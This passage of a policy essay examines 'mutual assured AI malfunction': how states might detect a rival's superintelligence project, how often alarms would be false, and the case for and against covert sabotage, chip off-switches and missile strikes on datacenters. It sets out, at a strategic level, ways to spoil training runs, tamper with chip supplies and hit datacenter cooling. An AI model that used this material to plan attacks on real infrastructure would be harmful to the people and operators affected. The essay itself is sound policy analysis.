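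| MIRI's draft agreement (November 2025) | Member states against any violator, member or not | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence | Cyber operations, seizure of chips, military attack | Recommends, as a last resort | Worldwide limits first, then sanctions and diplomacy, then force |
| *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* | States against anyone building outside the monitored system | Dangerous AI work outside the system | Off-switches, unilateral intervention | Recommends, in extreme cases | Loss of access to compute comes alongside the states' own measures |
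| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | The United States against China's main AI project | Theft of an American model | Cyberattack | Predicts, within a scenario | Controls have partly failed, but the attack answers the theft |

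## How a state would decide that the moment had come

Before attacking, a government would need to know that a rival project exists, where it runs, and how close it is to a dangerous capability. It would also have to conclude that waiting is worse than acting. Detecting and locating the project are ordinary intelligence problems, similar to finding a missile factory. Judging how close it is to a dangerous capability is harder, because the people building a model often can't predict what it will be able to do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, cites AI developers' inability to forecast how good their own next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. The decision to act rather than wait depends on a judgment about how events would go with and without an attack, which spying can't settle.

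### What sales records, satellites and power meters reveal

Sales records give a rough idea of how much compute a rival could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's finding that the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips are known. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit any hidden cluster to about ten times the size of xAI's Memphis cluster. A chip count also doesn't show whether a company is using its chips to train a superintelligence or to run customer service.

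Satellites are better for finding the building. Epoch AI looks for the cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations that large AI datacenters need. Construction takes months or years, so a series of pictures can show when crews clear the land and put on the roofs. Igor Morić of Princeton calculates that commercial satellites could together photograph every spot on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. But Epoch's catalog, which concentrates on the biggest datacenters, accounts for only about 15 percent of the world's leading chips.

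Small sites are much harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. The chillers for 1,000 H100-equivalents could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-meter shipping container. They cite Joshua Clymer's datacenter classifier, which detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. With so few small sites, the exact cutoff is unreliable.

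Electricity use can confirm a suspicion, since a datacenter draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have counted 137 of them in the United States. An investigator also needs the utility's records, which a hostile government won't hand over. A project might avoid the grid altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points to the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers, which can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. At 1 kW per chip, 100 MW could power 100,000 H100s. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so computing that takes 10 MW today would take about 2.5 MW in three years.

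A rival that expected an attack would try to hide its datacenters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes undersea training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents as technically feasible, but large runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is hard to do underwater. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because trucks and staff going in and out would not seem unusual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with news reports, suppliers' documents and inspections, but expects difficulty with a hidden site that has strong security. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

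Datacenter capacity is easier to estimate in a country that makes planning and permit records public. Epoch estimated the capacity of one Meta datacenter from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of the cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An analyst in Beijing could do the same, but an American analyst studying China would probably have fewer documents to work with.

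### Signs of what a project can do

Published models are the best public evidence of capability because anyone can test them, but they show only what a lab has chosen to release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three futures for a Chinese counterpart to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. In one of them, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumors, so a foreign government would know very little about the model it had most reason to fear.

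Published models can also make a lab look stronger than it is. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones by evading the export controls and by distillation, the copying method described earlier. If that is right, a strong Chinese release partly reflects access to American models, so it is weaker evidence that the lab could overtake them.

Staff movements might reveal a project that releases nothing publicly. If thirty well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, they would probably be working on something together, but it could be chip design or missile guidance. Only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring researchers' jobs, while six include satellites.

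Of these sources, only espionage might reveal both a project's internal test results and what its leaders intend to do with the system. It is also the most vulnerable to false information, because an informant may be lying or may sincerely repeat a manager's boast.

Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to see, because they need no new building and draw no extra power. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train. An algorithm that cuts the requirement tenfold reduces it to 10,000, about the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. Another tenfold improvement reduces it to 1,000, and a datacenter that size looks like a supermarket. Barnett and Scher (2025) raise a related worry in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* about post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after its initial training on a huge body of data. If a small amount of post-training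 were enough to make an existing model dangerous, other countries might get almost no warning.

Developers may also be able to divide a training run among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) admits that the institute's own draft agreement doesn't deal with this well enough.

### The observability objection and the reply

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, based his case against MAIM on these difficulties. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that rivals must see each other clearly to sabotage each other at the right moment, and that they won't. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine edited by Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

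Arnold describes two ways to misjudge the moment. In the first, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the second, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence before anyone in Washington knows there is something to stop.

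He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, compute and datacenters are poor proxies for progress, because a new algorithm may matter more. His example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and cost much less to build than comparable American models. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. There are many laboratories to watch, some with several sites. Finally, spying is dangerous, since a government can't easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to check on its AI project or steal it.

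A government that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence can wait for better information and risk losing everything, or attack on the information it has. Its rival can work this out too, and may decide to strike first. Arnold thinks MAIM could still work if states watched more indicators and agreed on clearer thresholds.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied the following month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had written about MAIM. In their view, MAIM offers a way to make this less chaotic through agreed inspections, continuing talks and threats that escalate in steps.

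This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is much less help to an official who has to decide whether the chips in Arnold's example are for a cloud service. A wrong decision could lead the state to attack the wrong target, even if the official could make the same mistake without MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If so, a rival would have time to notice and respond. Delaney also expects there to be time, but says that a rival may not notice a very fast recursion, and that a very slow one may never put the leader far enough ahead to be worth attacking. The argument works best at speeds between these extremes, but nobody has observed a full recursion, so how long one would take is unknown.

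Hendrycks and Khoja are most convincing about red lines, the acts that a state says it will answer with force. Critics had complained that MAIM doesn't define these lines precisely, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precision. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test what counts as sufficient. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets.

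But in both cases the defender can see what happened, because a blackout across Texas is obvious and a jet shows up on radar. A vague threshold may well frighten the other side, but it doesn't help a government tell how far the other side has gone. MIRI adds that automation of AI research tends to grow gradually, so a developer could use what strategists call salami slicing, automating a little more each month without any one month looking like the moment to attack.

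The remaining answer is transparency. Inspections could catch some of what satellites miss, including how much of the research the AI systems are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja don't really resolve this problem, though they suggest that rivals might choose mutual visibility over an all-out race. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that every additional assurance from inspections may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt.

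### What a threat of sabotage needs in order to deter

If the threat of sabotage deters a rival, no state has to decide whether to attack. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, list what deterrence would require. The red line must be clear, known to the other side, and drawn at the behavior the deterrer wants to prevent, and violations must be detectable. The deterrer must be able and willing to carry out the sabotage, and the other government must care enough about the damage to change course. Barnett and Scher suggest that one red line could be training a model that reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks.

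The proposals also require that a state be able to detect and respond to a rival's secret move from permitted AI to dangerous AI before the rival completes it. The time the rival would need is called its breakout time. If breakout takes six months and analysts need four to become confident that it is under way, the government has two months to decide and act. Better algorithms shorten breakout and slow detection, which leaves the government less time.

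Security at AI laboratories has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere. Such a level may not exist, because a measure that stops a skilled criminal gang will also hinder a spy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if security becomes too strong for covert sabotage and hacking. The threat would then rest on missiles alone, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

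Improved security is also hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival confirms its belligerent intentions if it hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency as pressure increases. But a company might harden its datacenter because it fears theft, or because its rival has announced that it may sabotage datacenters.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in datacenters. Both are easier to monitor than the skills of an unfinished model, and an earlier line leaves more time to respond. But it would also cover much innocent activity, including Arnold's cloud service, and tie attacks to chip controls much more closely than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. If Washington announced that it would not tolerate 200,000 advanced chips in one Chinese datacenter, China could cross the line by smuggling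 in chips, whatever they were for.

### How failed controls make the evidence worse

Failed export controls give the rival more compute and make that compute harder to count. A licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer, but nobody keeps such records of smuggled chips. The low and high ends of Epoch's smuggling estimate differ by enough chips to fill thirteen clusters of 100,000 each.

Buildings can also be misleading. An ordinary satellite photograph would not have shown that the server racks at Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary were empty. When chips are rented, the hardware may be visible and properly declared in Malaysia while the customer using it is elsewhere and the datacenter's owner is reluctant to identify them.

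Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, investigators would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. When export controls leak, investigators have to keep searching. Barnett and Scher think that if the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips right away, a secret datacenter would become much less likely.

Export controls also give companies with harmless aims a reason to hide their chips. A Chinese firm that runs a shopping app on smuggled chips will conceal them about as carefully as a secret superintelligence project would, so a hidden cluster is weaker evidence of a dangerous project than it would be if the chips were legal. A government that wants both to deny its rival compute and to know how the rival uses it therefore faces a tradeoff, because every licensed sale makes that use easier to monitor but gives the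 rival more compute.

### How often an alarm would be false

Even a fairly good warning system produces mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are false. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose an intelligence agency reviews a rival's AI program every three months. Assume a 2 percent chance at each review that the rival really is close to a dangerous capability (the base rate). If it is, the agency raises the alarm 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, the agency still raises the alarm 10 percent of the time, perhaps because of a chip stockpile or a boastful informant. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

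(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16 percent

If an agency is right 90 percent of the time and the rival is close in 20 of 1,000 reviews, the agency would catch 18 of those 20 cases and raise 98 false alarms in the other 980. More than five in six of its alarms would be false.

| Illustrative case | Base rate | Alarm if the danger is real | Alarm if it isn't | Chance that an alarm is real |
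|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Failed controls blur the chip count | 2% | 70% | 20% | 7% |
| Danger assumed to be more common | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |

In the second case the agency also misses six of the 20 real dangers instead of two, so failed controls can make both of Arnold's errors more common at once. In the third case, an official who already expects superintelligence soon will find the same alarm far more persuasive than one who doesn't, even though neither is misreading the evidence.

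A second source helps a lot if it is independent. Under the starting assumptions, a second alarm with the same error rates raises the probability from 16 to about 62 percent. But if a satellite analyst and an informant are both reacting to the same stockpile, the second alarm adds very little. Repeated reviews also make a false alarm more likely. If each review's errors are independent, three years of quarterly reviews of a rival that is never close carry about a 72 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

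Whether 16 percent is enough to justify an attack depends on the stakes. Let L be the harm an attack would prevent if the danger is real, minus the harm from retaliation, and let M be the harm from attacking a harmless project. If p is the probability that the danger is real, attacking is better than doing nothing when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × M. L therefore has to be more than about five times M at 16 percent, and more than about 14 times M at 7 percent.

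An official who thinks the winner will rule the world forever can set L so high that almost any warning would justify an attack. Stokes, who doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, should demand much better evidence. The formula also omits the option of waiting another month, which may add little risk if the suspected datacenter is still under construction.

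## Covert sabotage and cyberattack

Most writers who list ways to stop a rival's AI project put secret sabotage and hacking ahead of bombing, usually because the attacker can deny it, few people are likely to die, and states already tolerate a good deal of hacking. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) advise governments to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that they won't have to resort to physical ones. They call preparing such attacks a "tame" problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear measure of success, and deciding when to use them a "wicked" problem, one with no purely technical solution.

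### Why sabotage comes before bombing

The case for deniability depends on how unpredictable AI training is. Developers can't predict exactly how a large model will turn out, so a disappointing result may look like bad luck or a software bug. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would make many attacks deniable, allowing them to do serious harm "with minimal diplomatic fallout". Their precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility.

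However, a victim may not need proof of who attacked it, because only a few governments have both the skill to sabotage a leading AI project and a reason to try. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. This might protect the attacker, but it could also get a third country blamed. Large training runs also suffer many ordinary failures, including engineers' mistakes, and a government that expects sabotage could mistake any of them for an attack, especially in a crisis.

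Deniability also conflicts with deterrence. If the victim thinks a bug ruined its training run, it will fix the bug and carry on, having learned nothing about its rival's resolve. The attacker could admit the sabotage privately to the victim's leaders and deny it in public, which might help both governments avoid a public crisis. But the victim would then know whom to retaliate against. Full secrecy suits a state that only wants to slow a project down, but a state that wants its rival to give up the project has to reveal at least part of what it did.

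Spoiling an unfinished model would probably kill nobody, while a missile could kill everyone working at the datacenter. But some cyberattacks could harm people elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues include nearby power plants among the possible targets, and a plant that supplies a datacenter may also supply a hospital. Tampering with chips could affect people even further away. According to Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's processors are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Even an attacker who tampered only with chips used for AI training might not be able to control where they ended up.

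The belief that states tolerate cyber operations is the weakest of these reasons, because most of what they have tolerated is spying and fairly minor disruption. Stokes relies on this belief when he suggests that a cyberattack on an AGI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. Such attacks may be rare because they are hard to carry out, in which case sabotage may fail. If they are rare because governments have held back, nobody knows how a great power would react to losing its most valuable technology project.

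### What a saboteur might want to achieve

A saboteur might try to secretly spoil a training run, openly shut down a datacenter, or compromise the supply of chips. How to measure success and how the victim can recover both depend on the aim.

Sabotage meant to spoil a training run unnoticed succeeds if the developer spends its full budget on a mediocre model and never finds out why. The attacker may not know whether it succeeded. It would need access to the developer's internal test results, and even then it could only guess how good the model would otherwise have been. An intelligence agency could easily take credit for a failure it didn't cause, or give up on an operation that was working.

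Recovery depends mostly on when the victim notices the interference. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can return to one from before the interference began. If it starts on day 30 of a 100-day run and engineers notice on day 40, they lose about ten days of training, plus the time to find and close the breach. If they notice only at the end, they lose 70 days. They also have to work out which saved copies they can trust. The attacker therefore wants a fault small enough to stay hidden but large enough to matter, and there may be few faults that meet both conditions.

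Secret tampering could also backfire on a government that mainly fears its rival will lose control of the AI. The tampering might make the finished system less reliable without making it much less capable. The rival could then deploy it without knowing about the damage, which would increase the danger the sabotage was meant to prevent.

A visible shutdown is much easier to confirm than a hidden fault, because the site stops working. It also lets the attacker send a message and hint that more attacks will follow. But the chips may well survive. The victim can repair the power or cooling system, check its equipment and restart from a saved copy, perhaps at another datacenter. Unless the attacker can repeat the attack, it delays the victim only for as long as the repairs take, and the victim will be more alert the second time.

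Interfering with the chip supply works more slowly but could affect many projects at once. Hendrycks and colleagues mention chip factories as one place where recruited or blackmailed insiders might do damage. Sabotage could leave a rival with fewer usable chips, chips that wear out early, or chips it no longer trusts. The rival would have to test its stock, replace what it couldn't trust and perhaps find another supplier, which could take much longer than repairing a cooling system.

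Sabotaging a rival's chip supply is difficult because the United States and its rivals get many of their best chips from the same companies. Sabotage at TSMC would hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones, which buy less of its output. An American saboteur would have to target China's own foundries or tamper with particular shipments after they had left the factory. Smuggling makes tampering easier, because a company that buys restricted chips through a chain of middlemen can't check where they have been and can't easily complain to the manufacturer about defects.

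### The Farewell case

The CIA used an opening of this kind against the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. The Western allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and the KGB had an organization for getting around the restrictions. One of its officers, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing documents in 1981 to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July, and the Americans soon had thousands of pages showing what the Soviets had stolen and what they still wanted.

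In a 1996 account in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Gus Weiss, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, described a proposal he took to the agency's director, William Casey, in January 1982. He suggested letting Soviet buyers obtain some of the items on their wish list, modified to look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss wrote that Casey liked the idea, and that doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

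The program's existence is well established because Weiss, who took part in it, described it in the CIA's journal. Its effects are less certain. Weiss gave few details about them and had reason to be proud of the operation, and no public Soviet record confirms how much damage it did.

The famous part of the story, a pipeline explosion, is also the most doubtful, so it is a poor basis for estimating what sabotage can do. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss, wrote in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss mentions turbines in his article but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had run the KGB office in the region, recalled a pipeline explosion that year but blamed it on poor construction and said workers had quickly repaired the damage. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber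 conflict, examined Reed's claim in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* and found the evidence for it thin.

Cold War export controls didn't stop the Soviet Union from buying Western technology, but they pushed it toward secret purchases from sellers it couldn't vet, and the CIA used those purchases to carry out sabotage. A government whose AI chip controls leaked could do the same, so failed controls may create an opportunity for sabotage as well as a motive.

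Such an operation would probably not go as smoothly today. The Americans had the KGB's own list of the technology it wanted. Operators of a modern training cluster constantly watch for failing chips and would soon notice an unusual pattern. Sabotage also becomes less useful once the buyer suspects it, though suspicion still helps the saboteur because the buyer must then test all its equipment, including what nobody has touched. China has probably learned from the Soviet experience. There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with the licensed H200s during their required testing in the United States, but a cautious official in Beijing would almost certainly consider the possibility.

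### Tracking and disabling exported chips

Beijing already had a similar worry in 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to comply with the export rules. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American AI experts who supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and turning them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

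The regulator published no technical evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty, so the summons was a demand for answers, not a finding of guilt. It may also have suited a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But American interest in such features was real. Before introducing the Chip Security Act in May 2025, Representative Foster told Reuters he wanted rules to track exported chips and keep them from starting up without a proper license.

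Export controls and sabotage overlap when chips have built-in location checks or off-switches. A location check is an export control that keeps working after the sale. An off-switch would let the seller's government stop a foreign training cluster without a cyberattack or missile strike. If the buyer knows about the switch and accepts it, it is like a software license that the seller can cancel. If the seller hides it, the buyer has paid for equipment that the seller's government sabotaged in advance, much as Soviet buyers did. Even an open arrangement could become sabotage if Washington used the switch in a crisis for a purpose the buyer had not agreed to.

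Location data can also help a government plan an attack, since knowing where a rival's chips are solves part of the targeting problem. This gives honest buyers a reason to consider the risk before they accept tracking, and smugglers another reason to defeat it.

Nvidia called built-in tracking and disabling features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" in a statement released in English and Chinese soon after the summons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Although the company had a market in China to protect, its argument against off-switches is a serious one. If a single command could disable American chips around the world, Chinese hackers would want it as much as American officials would, and most of those chips are in the United States and allied countries. A check that only reports a chip's location is much less dangerous. The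 CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the center that Hendrycks directs, says that working prototypes of such checks already run on H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, which was close to passage in December 2026, would let officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes. Manufacturers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

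The lawmakers seem to have drawn this line deliberately. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that forbade any feature able to disable a chip "without due process" and left harsher measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, to a later study. The tracking requirement itself may also be weak. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. A smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips into place before they arrived.

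Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, Newsroom America reports. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. This would give the government an off-switch, because it could idle a cluster by refusing to renew the licenses. The bill would not affect Huawei's chips or the Nvidia chips already in China. It would also confirm the Chinese regulator's earlier suspicions and probably speed up China's move to domestic chips, which Washington could not switch off.

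Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a less one-sided version, in which states would hold joint off-switches for AI projects as part of a wider effort to keep mutual sabotage from escalating. This would remove the objection that only one country holds the switch. But a state that agreed would be letting a rival help decide when its most valuable computers run, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that before a serious scare.

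### The case that mutual sabotage won't work

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have written the fullest argument that these threats won't create a stable system. They list what makes nuclear deterrence work and look for each item in MAIM. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, radar can detect it in time, the victim knows who did it, and the victim's surviving weapons will almost certainly devastate the attacker. Both sides know all of this in advance. According to Wildeford and Delaney, AI offers no comparably clear line or warning, and nobody can be confident that an attack on an AI project would succeed.

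Doubts about success matter most for sabotage. Hackers may do too little damage, and the victim can repair a datacenter or move the training elsewhere. Developers are also learning to spread a training run across several sites, which leaves no single place to attack. A government that isn't sure its sabotage will work can't make a very convincing threat, so the rival may keep training anyway.

The threat of retaliation can also deter the attacker. The United States has held open a possible nuclear response to a severe cyberattack since at least its 2018 nuclear posture review, which Wildeford and Delaney cite. China's leaders might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, protecting its datacenters and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously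 riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also question the motive for sabotage. They argue that superintelligence might not bring world domination, because the leader may never get far ahead, rivals may steal its model, and nuclear weapons may still deter it. Even if superintelligence would bring domination, governments might not realize this in time. MAIM also depends on officials seeing a training run as a hostile act, but training an AI model is a normal commercial activity today, while an attack on a datacenter would shock almost everyone.

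Two commenters on the article defended MAIM. One, writing as an author of the original paper, answered that an intelligence recursion, the full automation of AI research, is a recognizable line because it would be slow enough for a rival to respond, the same reason Hendrycks and Khoja gave. The other argued that the gap between countries matters more than how capable any one system is. If AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage, which would give the country behind a motive for sabotage. This commenter also counted model theft as sabotage, since it narrows the gap without damaging anything.

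As the second commenter noticed, Wildeford and Delaney conflate two kinds of attack. When they say that attacks would be hard to trace, they are partly thinking of attacks by AI systems, such as a swarm with no clear operator. MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, whoever or whatever carries them out. Sabotaging a rival's datacenter also doesn't remove the rival's ability to sabotage yours, so the question of whether a state could still hit back is easier to answer than they suggest.

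The same commenter conceded that uncertainty about whether an attack would work makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but defended it mainly on the grounds that AI companies had terrible security and there were few leading datacenters. The commenter acknowledged that this defense will weaken as companies improve their security and build more sites. States might then have to keep their projects vulnerable on purpose, such as by agreeing to concentrate their chips or by threatening to attack anyone who builds a large datacenter underground.

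Wildeford and Delaney make the stronger case on stability. But they show only that sabotage is an unreliable way to keep the peace, and frightened governments often try unreliable things. A state could doubt every premise of MAIM and still order a cyberattack because it seemed better than doing nothing.

### Whether AI favors the attacker or the defender

This may change as AI systems get better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step full takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. This shows that AI can carry out a long attack, but the network had no active defenders, so whether AI can beat an alert security team remains untested here.

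The ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, since defenders can repair the flaws they find before an attacker uses them. Anthropic gave Mythos first to a group of large technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could start fixing flaws. These fixes don't protect against bribed employees, and how well they protect against cyberattacks depends on how fast defenders can install them. An AI company can update its own code in hours, but the industrial equipment that cools and powers a datacenter is harder to update, because operators may have to wait for the manufacturer's fix and then shut equipment down to install it.

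On balance, AI probably helps whichever country has the better AI. The leader can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws, and to break into a rival's, months before the rival has anything as good. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on the trailing country being able to cripple the leader. It would also make sabotage harder in the scenario that worries Stokes, in which China makes a surprise breakthrough, because American hackers would have to get past defenses that the new Chinese system had helped to build.

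Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows whether AI will favor attack or defense in cybersecurity, but they expect the most important AI projects to become much harder to penetrate as the stakes rise. A leading project could assign huge numbers of AI systems to finding and fixing its own bugs. Physical security would improve too, and AI surveillance could make it harder to get an agent inside. Even the best-equipped states might then be left with only the threat of missile strikes, as described earlier.

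*Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a state mistakenly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. Unable to sabotage the datacenter covertly, the state considers firing missiles at it to keep its threat credible, and so risks nuclear war. This could happen even if security were imperfect. If just one nuclear-armed state lacked hackers good enough to do serious damage, it would have little besides missiles to threaten with, even while its rivals could still choose sabotage.

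## Physical strikes and the delay an attack would buy

A state that can't hack a rival's AI project can still wreck the rival's datacenter in a physical attack, which cybersecurity doesn't prevent, if it knows where the datacenter is and can get a weapon past any defenses. It is less clear how much time this would gain, because the rival can start replacing its chips almost at once.

### Why datacenters are exposed

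Developers put as many training chips as they can on one site, which then needs substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. An attacker could stop the cluster by hitting any of these, because chips without power or cooling soon shut down. Big sites are also hard to hide. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) planned an AI campus that would draw 5 gigawatts and cover 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of where the first part was supposedly being built. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location, which hadn't been public.

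Datacenter operators have mostly planned for intruders and equipment failures. Amazon's datacenters have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that these can't stop a missile. The datacenters also have backup water, power and data connections, which help when equipment fails but help less if an explosion destroys the backups too.

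Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. They are probably right about a single building, since even good air defenses let some missiles through. A campus with a dozen halls is harder to destroy, because one missile may take out only one hall. Air defenses can't guarantee that such a campus survives, but they could force an attacker who wanted a limited strike to launch a large one.

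### Would burying a datacenter take too long?

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that moving datacenters underground is impractical. They write that an underground datacenter would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and would cost several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool, and a developer who later needed ten times as many chips could hardly enlarge it. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the long construction. MAIM depends on this argument because it assumes that no state can put its AI project out of reach. But the passage gives no source or calculation for the time or the cost.

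Construction time would be the more serious obstacle. By that estimate, an underground site would take between four and a half and seven and a half years if an ordinary one takes 18 months. If the largest clusters grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, a cavern designed for today's largest cluster and finished three years late would compete with surface clusters nearly 16 times as big. However, a government could train models above ground while it dug, and design the cavern for the chips it expected to have later. It would then be exposed to attack only during construction. Burial is therefore probably too slow if the race ends within about five years, but the delay would matter much less if the race continues into the late 2030s.

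The cost of an underground cluster looks more manageable than it did in early 2025. Reuters puts the price of the first gigawatt of the UAE campus at $30 billion. At that rate, a 5 GW site on the surface would cost $150 billion. The estimate of "several hundred billion" for an underground one is perhaps two or three times that. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A great power that believed its survival was at stake could pay for a buried cluster, though it would have less left to spend on chips.

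Heat is a better argument against burying a datacenter. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an underground cluster that draws 1 GW has to send about 1 GW of heat to the surface. The cooling towers and power lines would still be above ground, where an attacker could hit them. A strike on them would cause an outage but leave the chips intact. For a country under export controls, that would still be much better than losing the chips, since it can replace a cooling tower much more easily than a hundred thousand restricted chips.

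A government could also bury only the data it can't replace, such as a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. Companies in the United States, Europe and China already run datacenters in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, according to Reuters. These sites would be good places to store copies of a model, even if they are too small to train the next one.

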